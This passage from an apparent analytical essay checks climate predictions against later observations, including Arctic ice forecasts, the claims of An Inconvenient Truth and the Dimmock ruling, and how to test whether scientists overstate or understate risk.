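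Most specialists also rejected the early dates for physical reasons. Thin ice loses heat to the winter air faster than thick ice does, so it grows back faster, which slows the decline as the ice thins. The straight line also started in 1996 and ended in a record year, so it extended a run of chance losses into the future. Stroeve and colleagues thought ice in the models declined too slowly, yet they concluded only that an ice-free September was likely "well within this century". In the models, it arrived between 2050 and well after 2100.

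Al Gore repeated the early dates in speeches in 2008 and 2009. At the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009, he said Maslowski had estimated a 75% chance that the Arctic could be ice-free for part of the summer within five to seven years. Maslowski told *The Times* that he didn't know where the figure came from and would never give such an exact likelihood. Gore's office replied that it was a rough number from a conversation several years earlier.

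The forecasts of an ice-free Arctic were badly wrong. Researchers call the Arctic ice-free when less than 1 million square kilometres of ice remain, and from 2013 to 2016 the extent never fell below 4 million. England and colleagues write that the predictions "with hindsight look overly alarmist". Gore took his dates from someone else, but part of the error was his own. He presented an outlying view to a world audience with a precision that its author rejected, when the IPCC's models projected an ice-free Arctic in the second half of the century.

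### Two decades of slower loss

The decline in Arctic sea ice slowed sharply after 2005. England and colleagues found that September extent fell by 0.29 to 0.35 million square kilometres per decade over 2005–2024, depending on the dataset. Neither trend is statistically different from zero. The steepest 20-year decline, which ended in 2012, was four to five times faster. The slowdown appears in every month, and ice volume has also hardly changed since 2010.

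They then looked for similar pauses in CMIP5 and CMIP6 models with at least ten runs each. On average across the models, the chance of a 2005–2024 trend at least as weak as the observed one was nearly 20%. The only two models that never produced such a trend, UKESM1-0-LL and CanESM5-1, are hot models. As with the warming slowdown, the researchers chose the years after seeing the pause, so the 20% figure probably understates how common such pauses are.

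Despite the pause in its decline, summer Arctic sea ice is still at least 33% below its level at the start of the satellite record, according to the University of Exeter's *Temporary slowdown in melting of Arctic sea ice, study finds*. In the models, pauses like this one had about an even chance of lasting five more years and a one-in-four chance of lasting ten more.

The pause in winter sea-ice decline has already ended. Chan et al. (2026), in *Record low 2025 and 2026 ice extents restore Arctic winter sea-ice decline*, found that two record-low winters were enough to make the 20-year decline significant again. This also shows how fragile the evidence for a pause was. Their result does not cover September, the month the failed forecasts were about.

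### Why omissions usually make projections too low

If modellers leave out a process that can only add to the change, their projection will be too low even if the rest of the model is accurate. Faster ice flow is the clearest example, because it can only raise sea level. Scientists' caution may also have kept the estimates down, but leaving out faster ice flow would have lowered them by itself.

Whether a projection overstates or understates change depends on what it leaves out. The energy balance models of the 1970s left out the ocean's delaying effect on warming, so they produced too much warming for a given forcing. Maslowski's linear extrapolation of Arctic sea ice left out the faster winter growth of thin ice, so its projected loss was too fast. CMIP3 models simulated a decline in Antarctic winter sea ice of 1.8% per decade over 1973–2006, when the observed trend was essentially zero.

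Attempts to correct an omission can also overshoot. Rahmstorf and colleagues favoured a shortcut that avoids modelling ice sheets by assuming that the rate of sea level rise grows in proportion to warming. Their starting point of 3 mm a year at 0.8°C gives 4.9 mm a year at the roughly 1.3°C of recent years. The latest annual update of climate indicators puts the rate since 2018 at 3.8 mm a year (range 3.0 to 4.7), and the doubling reported by NASA implies a little over 4. The rule has therefore overestimated the rate by 15 to 30% so far, though it may become more accurate if the ice sheets respond late.

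The IPCC's sea-level projections no longer look clearly too low. In *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, Camargo tested the 2013 report's projections against satellite data for 2007–2022. The projections agreed with observations over 96% of the ocean's area, although the wide local uncertainty ranges make agreement fairly easy. The 2013 report tended to overestimate the rise from added water, which earlier reports had underestimated.

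## The claims of An Inconvenient Truth against the record

*An Inconvenient Truth*, which opened in US cinemas in May 2006, is a documentary that mostly shows former US vice president Al Gore giving a slide show about global warming. It won two Academy Awards the next year, and the British government sent a copy to every state secondary school in England. Critics of climate science still cite it as a record of failed predictions, while Gore's defenders think it has held up well.

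Gore also published a book with the same title and mostly the same pictures. Its wording sometimes differs from the film's, and some critics quote the book when they discuss the film.

### What Gore predicted

The film contains few predictions. John Nielsen-Gammon, the Texas state climatologist, searched it for the word "will" and found only five statements about the future climate (Nielsen-Gammon 2008). They concern carbon dioxide, Arctic ice, two sets of glaciers, and maps that people would have to redraw because of melting in Greenland. The search missed at least one other prediction because Gore said "gonna" when he warned that 40% of the world's people would face a serious water shortage within half a century.

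All of these except the one about maps have dates, so anyone can check them once the date has passed. Most of Gore's other claims need different tests. He described things that might happen, such as the loss of the Greenland ice sheet. A possibility without a date can't be proved false, but a speaker can still mislead people about how likely or how close it is. He also linked past events such as Hurricane Katrina to warming, and researchers can estimate how different those events would have been in a cooler climate. Some of the film's strongest messages come from pictures with no stated claim, and the best way to test those is to ask what an ordinary viewer would conclude from them.

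| Subject | Gore's words in the film | Science in about 2006 | By 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | At the top of his graph "within less than 50 years" | Rising by about 1.5 ppm a year since 1977 | About 430 ppm, rising by 2.5 ppm a year | Not due; probably too high |
| Kilimanjaro | No more snows "within the decade" | Ice shrinking since about 1880, mainly because the climate became drier | Some ice remains | Wrong |
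| Glacier National Park | "The park formerly known as Glacier" within 15 years | Many of the glaciers could be gone by 2030 | Glaciers smaller but still there | Wrong |
| Arctic summer ice | Gone "within the next 50 to 70 years" | Models mostly agreed | Much less ice, but far from none | Not due; plausible |
| Himalayan meltwater | "A very serious shortage" for 40% of people in half a century | Disputed | Glaciers shrinking | Not due; 40% looks too high |
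| Sea level | Up 20 feet "if this were to go" | Would take millennia | Rising by about 4 mm a year | True, but misleading about time |
| Atlantic circulation | No forecast, but a strong hint that Greenland could shut it down | Slowdown likely, shutdown very unlikely | No shutdown; scientists disagree about the risk | Possible; he overplayed the risk |
| Hurricanes | Warmer oceans cause "stronger storms" | Some evidence, much disputed | No increase in number; more evidence of greater intensity | Partly right, but too confident |

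Only the two glacier deadlines have passed, and Gore missed both.

### How high was the graph?

To show future carbon dioxide, Gore rode a scissor lift up the side of a giant graph. He never gave a number, and people have read the graph differently. Dana Nuccitelli put the top at around 500 ppm in Yale Climate Connections' *A look back at 'An Inconvenient Truth,' 20 years later* (2026). Jacobo (2026), in *'Scientists were dead right'*, an ABC News article, also gives 500 ppm, as if Gore had said it. Marlo Lewis (2010), in *Al Gore's Science Fiction*, read the matching chart in the book as roughly 620 ppm. (He is not the Lewis who criticises high estimates of climate sensitivity.)

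The book's text suggests a figure closer to Lewis's. Gore drew the carbon dioxide and temperature curves to similar scales, then asked readers to imagine a change "three times" as large as the one since the last ice age. Carbon dioxide rose by about 100 ppm after the ice age, and adding three times that to the pre-industrial level of 280 ppm gives about 580 ppm.

| Level in 2056 (ppm) | Average rise needed from 2026 (ppm a year) |
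|---|---|
| 500 | 2.3 |
| 580 | 5.0 |
| 620 | 6.3 |

Carbon dioxide has risen by about 2.5 ppm a year since 2006. If that continues, it will reach roughly 505 ppm in 2056. Gore's prediction is on course if the graph showed 500 ppm, but the annual rise would have to double immediately to reach 580 ppm. He told ABC News that renewable energy is the reason the world has not reached 500 ppm. That explanation is odd because his prediction was for 2056, which is still 30 years away.

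Lewis extended the average rise since 1977, 1.5 ppm a year, to predict 446 ppm in 2050. His projection gives 410 ppm for 2026, about 20 ppm below the actual level, and carbon dioxide will probably pass 446 ppm in the early 2030s. The level in 2050 will likely be about 490 ppm, between his prediction and the figure he read off Gore's chart, and somewhat closer to his prediction.

### Glaciers and Arctic ice

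"Within the decade there will be no more snows of Kilimanjaro," Gore said, just after introducing the glaciologist Lonnie Thompson. In the book he attributed the forecast to Thompson. The deadline passed in 2016 at the latest, and Nuccitelli confirms that remnants of the glaciers are still there. Skeptical Science points out that new snow also falls on the mountain during its two annual rainy seasons.

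Kilimanjaro was also a poor example of global warming. Lewis cites studies that date the start of the glacier's retreat to about 1880, when East Africa's climate turned much drier. The air at the glacier stays below freezing, so the ice mostly turns straight into vapour, and too little snow falls to replace it. Nuccitelli agrees that lower precipitation is the main cause, with global warming as a contributor.

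The prediction about Glacier National Park, in Montana, had a better basis. A 2003 study suggested that warming could remove many of the park's glaciers by 2030. But Gore gave an earlier date, about 2021, and his joke about the park's name implied that all of them would disappear. According to Nuccitelli, a 2019 study estimated that the last glaciers might survive until 2100.

Gore was right in both predictions that glaciers would shrink, and glacier loss has sped up worldwide since 2006. But the evidence did not support the date he gave for either of the two famous places he chose.

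Gore was more careful about the Arctic. He cited two studies in which summer ice disappears within 50 to 70 years, or between 2056 and 2076. Science News' *Changing climate* reported in 2016 that newer simulations had moved the date from about 2061 to 2052. Jacobo wrongly writes that the film predicted the ice would disappear within five years. Gore's most famous failed prediction, which used dates almost that early, comes from speeches he gave in 2008 and 2009.

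The Himalayan warning also covers the period to about 2056. Gore said that 40% of the world's people get their drinking water from rivers and springs that draw more than half their flow from glaciers. Lewis objected that the water comes mostly from melting snow, and that if glaciers melted faster, they would increase the supply for some decades. Nuccitelli supports the general concern but puts the number of people who depend on mountain glaciers at 2 billion, only about a quarter of the world's population.

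### An implied warming of 18°C

Gore made his worst exaggeration without giving a number. He showed 650,000 years of carbon dioxide and temperature records from Antarctic ice, in which the two curves rose and fell together. He said the low point of the temperature curve meant "a mile of ice over your head" in the northern United States. He then rode a lift up to the future level of carbon dioxide on the graph and asked what "that much on the warm side" would be.

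Anyone who follows the film's graph of carbon dioxide and temperature will expect the temperature line to rise as far as the carbon dioxide line. Nielsen-Gammon calculated that this would mean about 18°C of warming for doubled carbon dioxide, roughly five times the accepted figure, and called this implication the film's most serious flaw.

The graph misleads for several reasons:

- Each extra ppm has less effect than the one before. By the formula 5.35 × ln(C/C₀), the rise from an ice-age level of 180 ppm to 280 ppm adds 2.4 W/m² of forcing, and the rise from 280 to 560 ppm adds 3.7. The second rise is 2.8 times as tall on the graph but has only 1.6 times the effect.
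- Carbon dioxide did not cause the ice ages by itself. The most plausible account, according to Schmidt and Mann (2007), in *Convenient Untruths*, is that changes in the Earth's orbit warmed the Southern Ocean, which released carbon dioxide, which then caused more warming. Melting ice and snow added to it.
- Antarctica's temperature changes more than the planet's. Gore himself said later in the film that 5°F of global warming means more than 12°F at the poles. At that ratio, 18°C in Antarctica is about 7.5°C for the whole planet.

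Scientists disagreed about how much this mattered. The climate scientist Eric Steig thought the film handled the science "admirably". In *Al Gore's movie*, Steig (2006) reports that several of his colleagues complained about the ice-core scene because extending the curves gives more than 10°C of warming by 2100. He disagreed, since Gore never stated how much warming goes with a given amount of carbon dioxide and was right that the gas mattered in the ice ages. Steig is right that Gore never stated this, but Gore's question has no point unless viewers extend the curve, so Nielsen-Gammon has the better argument.

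The one figure Gore gave for global warming was reasonable. He used an increase of 5°F (2.8°C) as an example, without giving a date, and said it was "on the low end of the projections". Hausfather estimates 2.9°C for 2100 under the policies of 2025, so Gore's figure is now close to the middle of the projections.

### Nine points in a British court

Stuart Dimmock, a school governor with two sons at state schools, went to court in 2007 to stop the government from distributing the film. English law forbids schools to promote partisan political views and requires them to present political issues in a balanced way. Both sides agreed that the film was political.

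In *Dimmock v Secretary of State for Education & Skills*, Burton (2007) accepted government expert Peter Stott's view that Gore's account of the causes and likely effects of climate change was "broadly accurate". The judge also found that vast amounts of research supported the film's central claims: the planet is warming, mainly because of greenhouse gases; this will do significant harm; and people can reduce it.

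Dimmock's lawyer submitted a long list of alleged errors. Burton picked out nine, and usually put the word "errors" in quotation marks. He was deciding whether teachers needed a warning about these points, and stressed that he was not analysing the science. He compared the points with Stott's evidence and the IPCC's 2007 report, which came out after the film and which both sides accepted as the scientific consensus. So the judgment shows how far Gore departed from the consensus of 2007, but not whether later events proved him right.

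Gavin Schmidt and Michael Mann replied to each point a few days later, but they were not neutral. Gore credited one of his temperature graphs to Thompson, but Skeptical Science traced it to Mann's own "hockey stick" reconstruction of past temperatures, joined to thermometer data.

| Subject | Burton's objection | Schmidt and Mann's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Sea level | A rise of this size would take millennia | Gore gave no timescale, and the sea was once that high |
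| Pacific islands | No evidence that anyone had evacuated to New Zealand | Tuvalu had asked New Zealand to be ready |
| Atlantic circulation | A shutdown is very unlikely | Few scientists rule out a large change |
| Ice cores | The graphs do not prove what Gore said they did | He called the relationship complicated, and his main point was right |
| Kilimanjaro | Nobody can show that human-caused warming is the main cause | Nearly all tropical mountain glaciers are retreating |
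| Lake Chad | Population, over-grazing and regional climate are likelier causes | Lower rainfall is the main cause, and humans caused part of that |
| Hurricane Katrina | Too little evidence to blame warming | Gore never said that warming caused it |
| Polar bears | The only study found four drowned bears, after a storm | The drownings were real and unusual |
| Coral reefs | It is hard to separate warming from overfishing and pollution | Warming and other stresses do cause bleaching |

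Schmidt and Mann concluded that none of the nine was an error, except perhaps for "one unwise choice of tense" about the islands. That is too generous to Gore, who said that the citizens of "these Pacific nations have all had to evacuate to New Zealand". None had, and New Zealand was willing to resettle only 75 people a year. Schmidt and Mann also defended the Kilimanjaro example by referring to the "imminent demise" of the ice, which is still there 19 years later.

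Gore's defenders had a stronger case on coral. Gore had said that reefs were bleaching "because of global warming and other factors", so he had already included much of the qualification that Burton wanted.

Gore's sea-level claim and the criticism of it both have merit. Gore described what would happen if the sea rose 20 feet, and it did stand about that much higher 125,000 years ago. But he showed Manhattan and Shanghai under water and asked viewers to imagine a hundred million refugees, without saying that the rise might take a very long time. Burton called the scene "distinctly alarmist". At the present rate of about 4 mm a year, a 20-foot rise would take around 1,500 years, though the rate is increasing.

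As Nielsen-Gammon noted, how catastrophic a sea level rise of several metres would be depends heavily on how fast it comes. A country can move a city over a thousand years much more easily than over fifty. It is therefore hard to accept Skeptical Science's argument that the timing is "something of a distraction" if people know the rise is coming.

Scientists still disagree about the future of the Atlantic circulation, which carries warm water north and helps to keep Europe mild. Gore said a flood of meltwater shut it down at the end of the last ice age. He said North America's glaciers are now gone, but pointed to Greenland as another big chunk of ice nearby. The IPCC's models in 2007 showed the current slowing by about 30% by 2100. In 2016 an oceanographer told Science News that the doomsday scenario was "overblown". Nuccitelli describes a 2026 study that found the most pessimistic models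 match observations best, and that the circulation could weaken enough this century to risk collapse. The study used an emergent constraint, so an error that the models share could bias its result. No shutdown has happened, and instruments have measured the current directly only since 2004.

Burton made no order against the government except for costs. During the hearing, the government had agreed to send every school printed guidance covering the nine points. Burton wrote that without the case and the new guidance, distributing the film would have broken the law. Accounts that say only that a judge found nine errors, or only that the film could stay in schools, are incomplete.

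Burton did not consider whether Gore's dates were right. He discussed only the cause of the snow loss on Kilimanjaro, and Glacier National Park wasn't among the nine points.

### Hurricanes and Katrina

Gore said that warmer oceans cause stronger storms, and illustrated this with Katrina, which gained strength over warm water before it flooded New Orleans in 2005. In the book he went further and wrote of a "strong, new emerging consensus" that warming had significantly increased the duration and intensity of hurricanes.

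No such consensus existed. One study had found that an index of hurricane power had risen by 50% since the mid-1970s, but other researchers suspected that the index had risen only because better satellites detected more of the storms. Lewis quotes a statement by 120 scientists at a World Meteorological Organization meeting that "no consensus has been reached on this issue".

In 2016, Science News judged that the number of hurricanes had fallen somewhat and that their intensity had not changed much yet. Jacobo wrote in 2026 that evidence is growing that warming makes storms more intense and lets them strengthen faster as they approach land. The political scientist Bjorn Lomborg reported in the Inquirer's *Assessing legacy of Al Gore's climate warnings* (2026) that the number of hurricanes and their total energy have declined slightly since 1980.

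These findings are compatible because total energy is a sum over all storms, so it can fall if there are fewer of them, even while the strongest get stronger. Lomborg also says that the film predicted more frequent hurricanes. Gore did list record numbers of storms, including ten typhoons in Japan in 2004, but his only general claim in the film was that storms would be stronger. However, Lomborg's energy figures count against the book, because total energy also depends on how long storms last.

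Schmidt and Mann are right that Gore never said warming caused Katrina. But Nielsen-Gammon noticed that Gore confused long-term warming with the storm's move from cooler to warmer water, which strengthened Katrina and would have happened anyway. Viewers could easily conclude that Katrina was a climate prediction come true, when badly designed levees and poor evacuation planning did much to turn the storm into a disaster. Later research gave Gore some support. Nuccitelli cites a 2025 analysis that found climate change had increased the storm's damage by at least a quarter. Nobody could have known that in 2006, so it doesn't justify how confidently he used the example.

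Other links were weaker. Gore connected the spread of West Nile virus in the United States with warming, but the virus spread because it was new to a continent full of suitable mosquitoes. He also said that the effect of the US Clean Air Act was visible to the naked eye in Antarctic ice. Steig said this is impossible.

### Two verdicts after 20 years

Nuccitelli and Lomborg both reviewed the film for its twentieth anniversary in May 2026 and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Nuccitelli, who says the film helped lead him to climate journalism, found it "imperfect but predominantly accurate". Lomborg, who runs a think tank and has long criticised climate policy, wrote that many of the film's most alarming predictions "have failed to materialize". Newsweek's *Data vs. Drama* (2026) is another edition of his column.

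Nuccitelli gives more of the evidence against his own view. He admits that the Kilimanjaro claim was wrong and that the Glacier National Park claim "has not quite borne out". That wording understates the error, since the forecast may be about 80 years too early. His reading of the carbon dioxide graph is probably too kind. But he is right that the basic science has held up and that most of the effects Gore described have continued to grow.

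Lomborg leaves out both failed deadlines, although they are the best evidence for his case. Some of his other examples are weak. He cites a decline of more than 25% in the area burned each year, but Gore hardly discussed wildfires. In the transcript *An Inconvenient Truth* (2007), Gore mentions fires mainly as a source of carbon dioxide.

Lomborg also points out that polar bear numbers have more than doubled, from about 12,000 in the 1960s to over 26,000, because hunting, the main threat to them, declined. That is a fair reply to anyone who thought the bears were already dying out. But Gore gave no population forecast, and a comparison with the 1960s doesn't show what has happened since 2006. A recovery from hunting also doesn't show that bears can survive without sea ice.

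Some of Gore's critics also made predictions. The hurricane forecaster Bill Gray said in 2006 that people would look back in 15 to 20 years "and see what a hoax this was", according to the Washington Examiner's *An Inconvenient Truth at 20*. Instead, the years from 2015 to 2025 were the 11 hottest on record. Lewis was right at the time to criticise Gore for saying that warming was speeding up, because the rate had been steady at about 0.17°C per decade for 30 years. But Lewis expected the rate to stay there, and it has probably increased since.

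Roger Pielke Jr. thinks the accuracy of the film's claims matters less than the film's effect on scientists. In *The Legacy of Al Gore's "An Inconvenient Truth" 20 Years Later*, he argues that Gore drew them into partisan politics.

### Hazards, deaths and losses

Much of the disagreement between Nuccitelli and Lomborg arises because Nuccitelli writes mainly about hazards, such as heat, heavy storms and rising seas, while Lomborg's main evidence is about deaths. By his figures, floods, droughts, storms and wildfires killed nearly half a million people a year in the 1920s and now kill fewer than 10,000, although the world's population has quadrupled.

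A hazard kills people only if it reaches them and they can't protect themselves. A simple way to write this is

deaths = hazard × people exposed × share of them who die

Suppose deaths fell by 97% while the number of people exposed quadrupled. Deaths per exposed person would then have fallen to 0.03/4, or 0.75%, of what they were. An exposed person's risk of dying in equally dangerous weather would have fallen by 99.3% if the weather stayed the same, or by 99.6% if it became twice as dangerous. The death figures fit both cases, so they can't be used to tell whether the weather got worse.

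The death figures do show that warnings, transport, better buildings and higher incomes save a huge number of lives, which is Lomborg's best point. Viewers who expected climate disasters to kill more people each decade have been wrong so far, at least about the disasters on his list.

That list omits heat waves, the hazard that warming affects most directly. Gore put the death toll of Europe's 2003 heat wave at 35,000, more than three times the yearly figure Lomborg gives for his four hazards together. Nuccitelli cites a 2016 study that attributed about half the heat wave's deaths in London and Paris to global warming. Lewis had argued that an unusual pressure pattern, not warming, caused the heat wave. Both can be true, because the pattern brought the hot air and the warmer climate made it hotter.

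Deaths from a hazard can fall even while the hazard grows. Lewis reports that heat-related deaths fell steadily in 28 US cities between the mid-1960s and the late 1990s, even though the cities got hotter.

Financial losses, by contrast, usually overstate any worsening of the weather, because they also rise when people put more, and more expensive, buildings in the way of storms. Gore presented rising insurance losses as a sign of worse weather. Pielke adjusted US hurricane damage for growth in population, wealth and prices, and found no long-term change. But adjusted losses could have stayed flat even as storms worsened, if stronger buildings and better flood defences had reduced the damage from each storm.

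| Measure | Trend | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from floods, droughts, storms and wildfires | Down by over 97% since the 1920s | Warnings, incomes, rescue, building quality |
| Insured losses up to 2005 | Up | More property in risky places, more insurance |
| US hurricane damage, adjusted for growth | No long-term change | Building standards, flood defences |
| Number and total energy of hurricanes since 1980 | Slightly down | Natural variability |
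| Global temperature | Up; 2015–2025 were the 11 hottest years | Natural variability |

Gore and Lomborg therefore made similar mistakes. Gore used rising losses as evidence that the weather was getting worse, and Lomborg cited falling deaths to answer a claim that disasters were getting worse. Only the last two rows measure the climate itself, and they show different trends because they cover different hazards. Whether climate change is making disasters worse depends on the hazard, and on whether "worse" refers to the weather or the harm.

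### Why the film says little about climate models

The film's mistakes are weak evidence against climate models because Gore hardly used them. Nielsen-Gammon suspected that Gore thought models were too abstract for a general audience. Gore based his case on events that had already happened, which is why he relied so heavily on single storms and glaciers.

Gore based his failed glacier deadlines on recent trends, and a climate model with perfect physics would not have corrected them. His prediction about carbon dioxide depends on what people burn. The 18°C of warming he implied is far above anything the models projected. These were errors in a public presentation of the science, and Gore could have avoided the last one by showing the model projections.

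The film's successes are equally weak evidence in favour of models. Gore was right that the planet would keep warming, but so was Lewis, who extended a straight line. Any model with a climate sensitivity of 2, 3 or 5°C would have projected more warming after 2006, so the fact that warming continued doesn't help to choose between them.

Gore mentioned computer models once, saying they had "long ago predicted" the warming of the oceans. Lewis disputed his claim that this warming was beyond natural variability, but accepted that it matched the models. Only one of Gore's dated predictions could test climate models, the loss of Arctic summer ice, and the earliest date he gave for that is 2056.

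## Testing whether scientists overstate or understate risk

Gore was a politician describing other people's research. Some critics make the more serious charge that researchers themselves exaggerate the danger because alarm attracts attention and money. In a 2013 paper, *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued the reverse, that climate scientists lean towards cautious estimates because they distrust dramatic results.

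Scientists could overstate or understate risk even with accurate models, because people still decide which futures to study, how wide to make the ranges and what to put in the summary. Researchers have tested those decisions in several ways, some much better than others.

### Do the ranges contain what happened?

A scientist who gives 90% ranges for many quantities is well calibrated if about nine in ten outcomes fall inside them. The misses should also fall about evenly above and below the ranges.

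Suppose a panel gives 90% ranges for 20 unrelated quantities, and five outcomes fall outside them. A well-calibrated panel would miss about two, and five or more only 4% of the time, so the ranges were probably too narrow. If all five outcomes were worse than the panel's upper limits, the evidence that it understates risk would be much stronger. With a well-calibrated panel, each outcome has only a 5% chance of exceeding its upper limit, and five or more of the 20 would do so about once in 400 tries.

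The test needs many independent forecasts. If a panel's "90%" ranges contained only 70% of outcomes, checking 20 ranges would reveal the problem about three-quarters of the time, but checking ten would reveal it only about a third of the time.

Climate scientists have made few forecasts of this kind. Many of their ranges are for 2100, depend on a scenario and rest on related models. The IPCC often gives only a "likely" range, meaning at least a 66% chance that the outcome falls within it, so up to a third of outcomes can fall outside such ranges without the ranges being wrong. A forecaster can also pass the test by giving very wide ranges.

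Scientists can make their uncertainty ranges too narrow without any political motive. Experts tend to be overconfident, according to *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions*, which gives old estimates of the speed of light and the mass of the electron as examples. Overconfident climate scientists would understate the worst outcomes even if their best estimates were right.

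### Which way do the revisions go?

A scientist who expects to raise an estimate next year should raise it now. Suppose a scientist estimates 60 cm of sea level rise, and a forthcoming study will move that estimate to either 50 or 70 cm. If the two are equally likely, 60 cm is the right estimate now. If the scientist thinks 70 cm is three times as likely as 50 cm, the expected next estimate is 65 cm, and the scientist should raise the current estimate to 65 cm.

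An outsider shouldn't be able to guess the direction of a good forecaster's next revision. Five revisions in a row in the same direction would be suspicious, since that would happen by chance only one time in 16.

Unbiased estimates are revised up and down equally often only if upward and downward surprises are about the same size. Suppose there is a 90% chance that sea level will rise 0.5 m and a 10% chance that it will rise 2 m, for an average of 0.65 m. A study that settles the question will lower the estimate by 0.15 m nine times in ten and raise it by 1.35 m one time in ten. A forecaster whose estimates include unlikely disasters should therefore expect mostly small downward revisions.

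The IPCC has tended to lower the levels of warming at which it considers risks moderate or high. In its fifth assessment, the risk of large-scale changes such as the loss of an ice sheet became moderate at about 1.6°C of warming and high at about 4°C. The 2018 special report on 1.5°C lowered these thresholds to 1°C and 2.5°C because of new evidence about West Antarctica. The sixth assessment also rated many risks higher than the fifth had at the same level of warming.

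This pattern suggests that earlier authors understated the risks, but later authors may instead have had a stricter idea of what counts as high risk. The thresholds are judgements, and nobody can check most of them against an outcome yet.

Brysse and colleagues mention that revisions may also run in one direction because people stay too close to earlier numbers. Suppose a panel's first estimate is 30 cm when the evidence supports 50, and each later report closes half of the remaining gap. The next estimates would rise to 40, 45 and 47.5 cm. If the panel had started at 70, every revision would be downward. So slow updating can produce a run of revisions in one direction even if nobody wishes to avoid alarm.

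The IPCC's other estimates have not all risen. Its likely range for equilibrium climate sensitivity narrowed at both ends, from 1.5–4.5°C in 2013 to 2.5–4°C in 2021. Its central estimates of sea level rise have gone both up and down.

### Mostly bad surprises in the newspapers

In *Global warming estimates, media expectations, and the asymmetry of scientific challenge*, Freudenburg and Muselli (2010) examined whether news reports of new research leaned consistently in one direction. They searched the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal* for articles published only in January, February, July and August, when editors take most interest in stories about temperature. They then judged whether each article described climate change or its effects as worse than scientists had expected, about as expected, or milder.

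| Years | Worse | As expected | Milder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2002 | 89 | 13 | 4 |
| 2008 | 28 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 117 | 15 | 5 |

Freudenburg and Muselli's explanation is that outsiders attack alarming research much harder than reassuring research. They took the idea from Paul Hirt's work on logging in US national forests. Industry hired experts to challenge research that supported less logging, and nobody challenged the optimistic estimates as vigorously. The accepted "sustainable" level of logging ended up more than twice as high as later research supported. Freudenburg and Muselli think fossil-fuel companies and their allies have put similar pressure on climate science.

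One objection is that newspapers may prefer to report findings that are worse than expected. Freudenburg and Muselli chose these four newspapers partly to answer this objection, because an earlier study had found that the newspapers exaggerated scientific disagreement about climate change. But they also explain that science reporters usually write the articles about new findings, while political commentators appear mainly in policy stories. A newspaper can therefore give sceptics too much space in its policy stories and still prefer alarming studies for its science pages.

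If new findings were split evenly between worse and better than expected, the worse ones would have to have been 23 times as likely to reach print. Several filters could together produce a ratio that large, because their effects multiply. If journals were three times as likely to publish a bad surprise, press offices twice as likely to promote it and editors four times as likely to run it, the combined ratio would be 24.

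The sorting also depended on judgement, and the senior investigator only spot-checked it. Of the 137 articles, 97 were about the implications of warming, for which scientists may often have had no earlier estimate. Freudenburg and Muselli urge caution. Their result is good evidence that newspaper readers saw mostly findings that were worse than expected, but weak evidence that the IPCC had understated the risks. A better test would take every paper from a fixed list of journals and compare its numbers with those in the latest IPCC report.

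### Asking experts for odds

Researchers can also ask experts for probabilities directly, which is most useful where models are poor. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, did this for the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets because ice-sheet models still had "severe limitations". The experts considered two scenarios, one in which warming settles at 2°C and one in which it settles at 5°C.

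*Iceman Cometh*, in Resources, describes the method as treating each expert as a statistical hypothesis to test. The experts give ranges for the ice sheets and also for questions whose answers the organisers can check. Suppose one expert's 90% ranges contain nine of ten known answers and another's contain only five. A well-calibrated expert would get five or fewer about once in 600 tries, so the second expert's views on ice sheets should count for very little.

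Bamber and colleagues concluded that planners should consider a sea level rise of more than 2 m this century. *Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections* (2018) gives the IPCC's 2013 likely range for unchecked emissions as 52 to 98 cm. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the top of a likely range is not a worst case. But if the IPCC's uncertainty followed an ordinary bell curve, there would be only a 5% chance of a rise above about 1.15 m. The experts evidently thought extreme outcomes were more likely than that curve implies. Willy Aspinall, who helped to run the study, said in a University of Bristol announcement that looking only at the likely range would probably lead to "a poor evaluation of the true risks".

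Part of the risk comes from ice losses that happen together. Suppose Greenland and West Antarctica each have a 5% chance of losing ice extremely fast. The chance that both do is one in 400 if the two are independent, but it could be as high as one in 20 if the same conditions cause both. Accounting for such links raised the estimates by roughly 15%. The experts gave the ice sheets a 5% chance of adding more than 7.5 m to sea level by 2200 in the 5°C scenario.

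The way researchers combine the answers can also hide extremes. If one expert expects 10 to 30 cm and another 50 to 150 cm, averaging the limits gives 30 to 90 cm. This leaves out nearly all of the first expert's range and much of the second's. Mixing the two experts' full probability distributions would keep both views.

Questions with known answers can test how well experts judge their own knowledge, but not whether anyone understands a process that nobody has observed. This is the method's greatest weakness. Experts also read the same papers, so they can share the same mistakes. In 2019 the ice-cliff hypothesis was still new, and the later Thwaites simulation has weakened it. Elicitation is a good way to find out how uncertain specialists are, but it can't show that the IPCC's lower figures were wrong.

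### Counting words

The IPCC uses a fixed vocabulary for certainty, with confidence ranging from "very low" to "very high" and likelihood from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, counted 3,191 of these terms in the 2013 report on physical science. The average confidence was medium. In the summary for policymakers, 59% of the confidence terms were medium or lower, and the top category of certainty did not exceed 8% in any part of the report's main text.

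They described this tone as "remarkably conservative", but the count can't show that. Medium confidence is the right label for medium evidence, and a report on current research will spend many pages on open questions. Hedging also doesn't always make a danger look smaller, since authors can hedge reassuring findings too. The useful test is to check how often the claims proved correct. If 95 of 100 "likely" claims did, the authors could have used a stronger term for many of them.

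*Betting on the best case* (Jehn, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) compared how often IPCC reports mention each level of warming with how probable that level is. It found that the reports overrepresent 1.5 and 2°C and that warming of 3°C or more is "severely neglected". A follow-up, *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (Jehn, Kemp and colleagues), found that only 14% of the temperature mentions in the sixth assessment were in the higher range.

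Counting how often scenarios are mentioned gives the opposite impression. In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) found that RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 make up roughly half of the scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent reports on impacts. A critic made a similar point in an online discussion of *Betting on the best case*.

The counts of how often authors mention particular temperatures and RCP8.5 can both be correct. Authors often mention 1.5 and 2°C because governments adopted them as targets in the Paris Agreement, and they often mention RCP8.5 because so many modellers used it. Neither count shows whether the IPCC described the risks accurately. A severe outcome with a 5% chance may deserve far more than 5% of the research, so it isn't clear that attention should match probability.

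### The argument that scientists avoid drama

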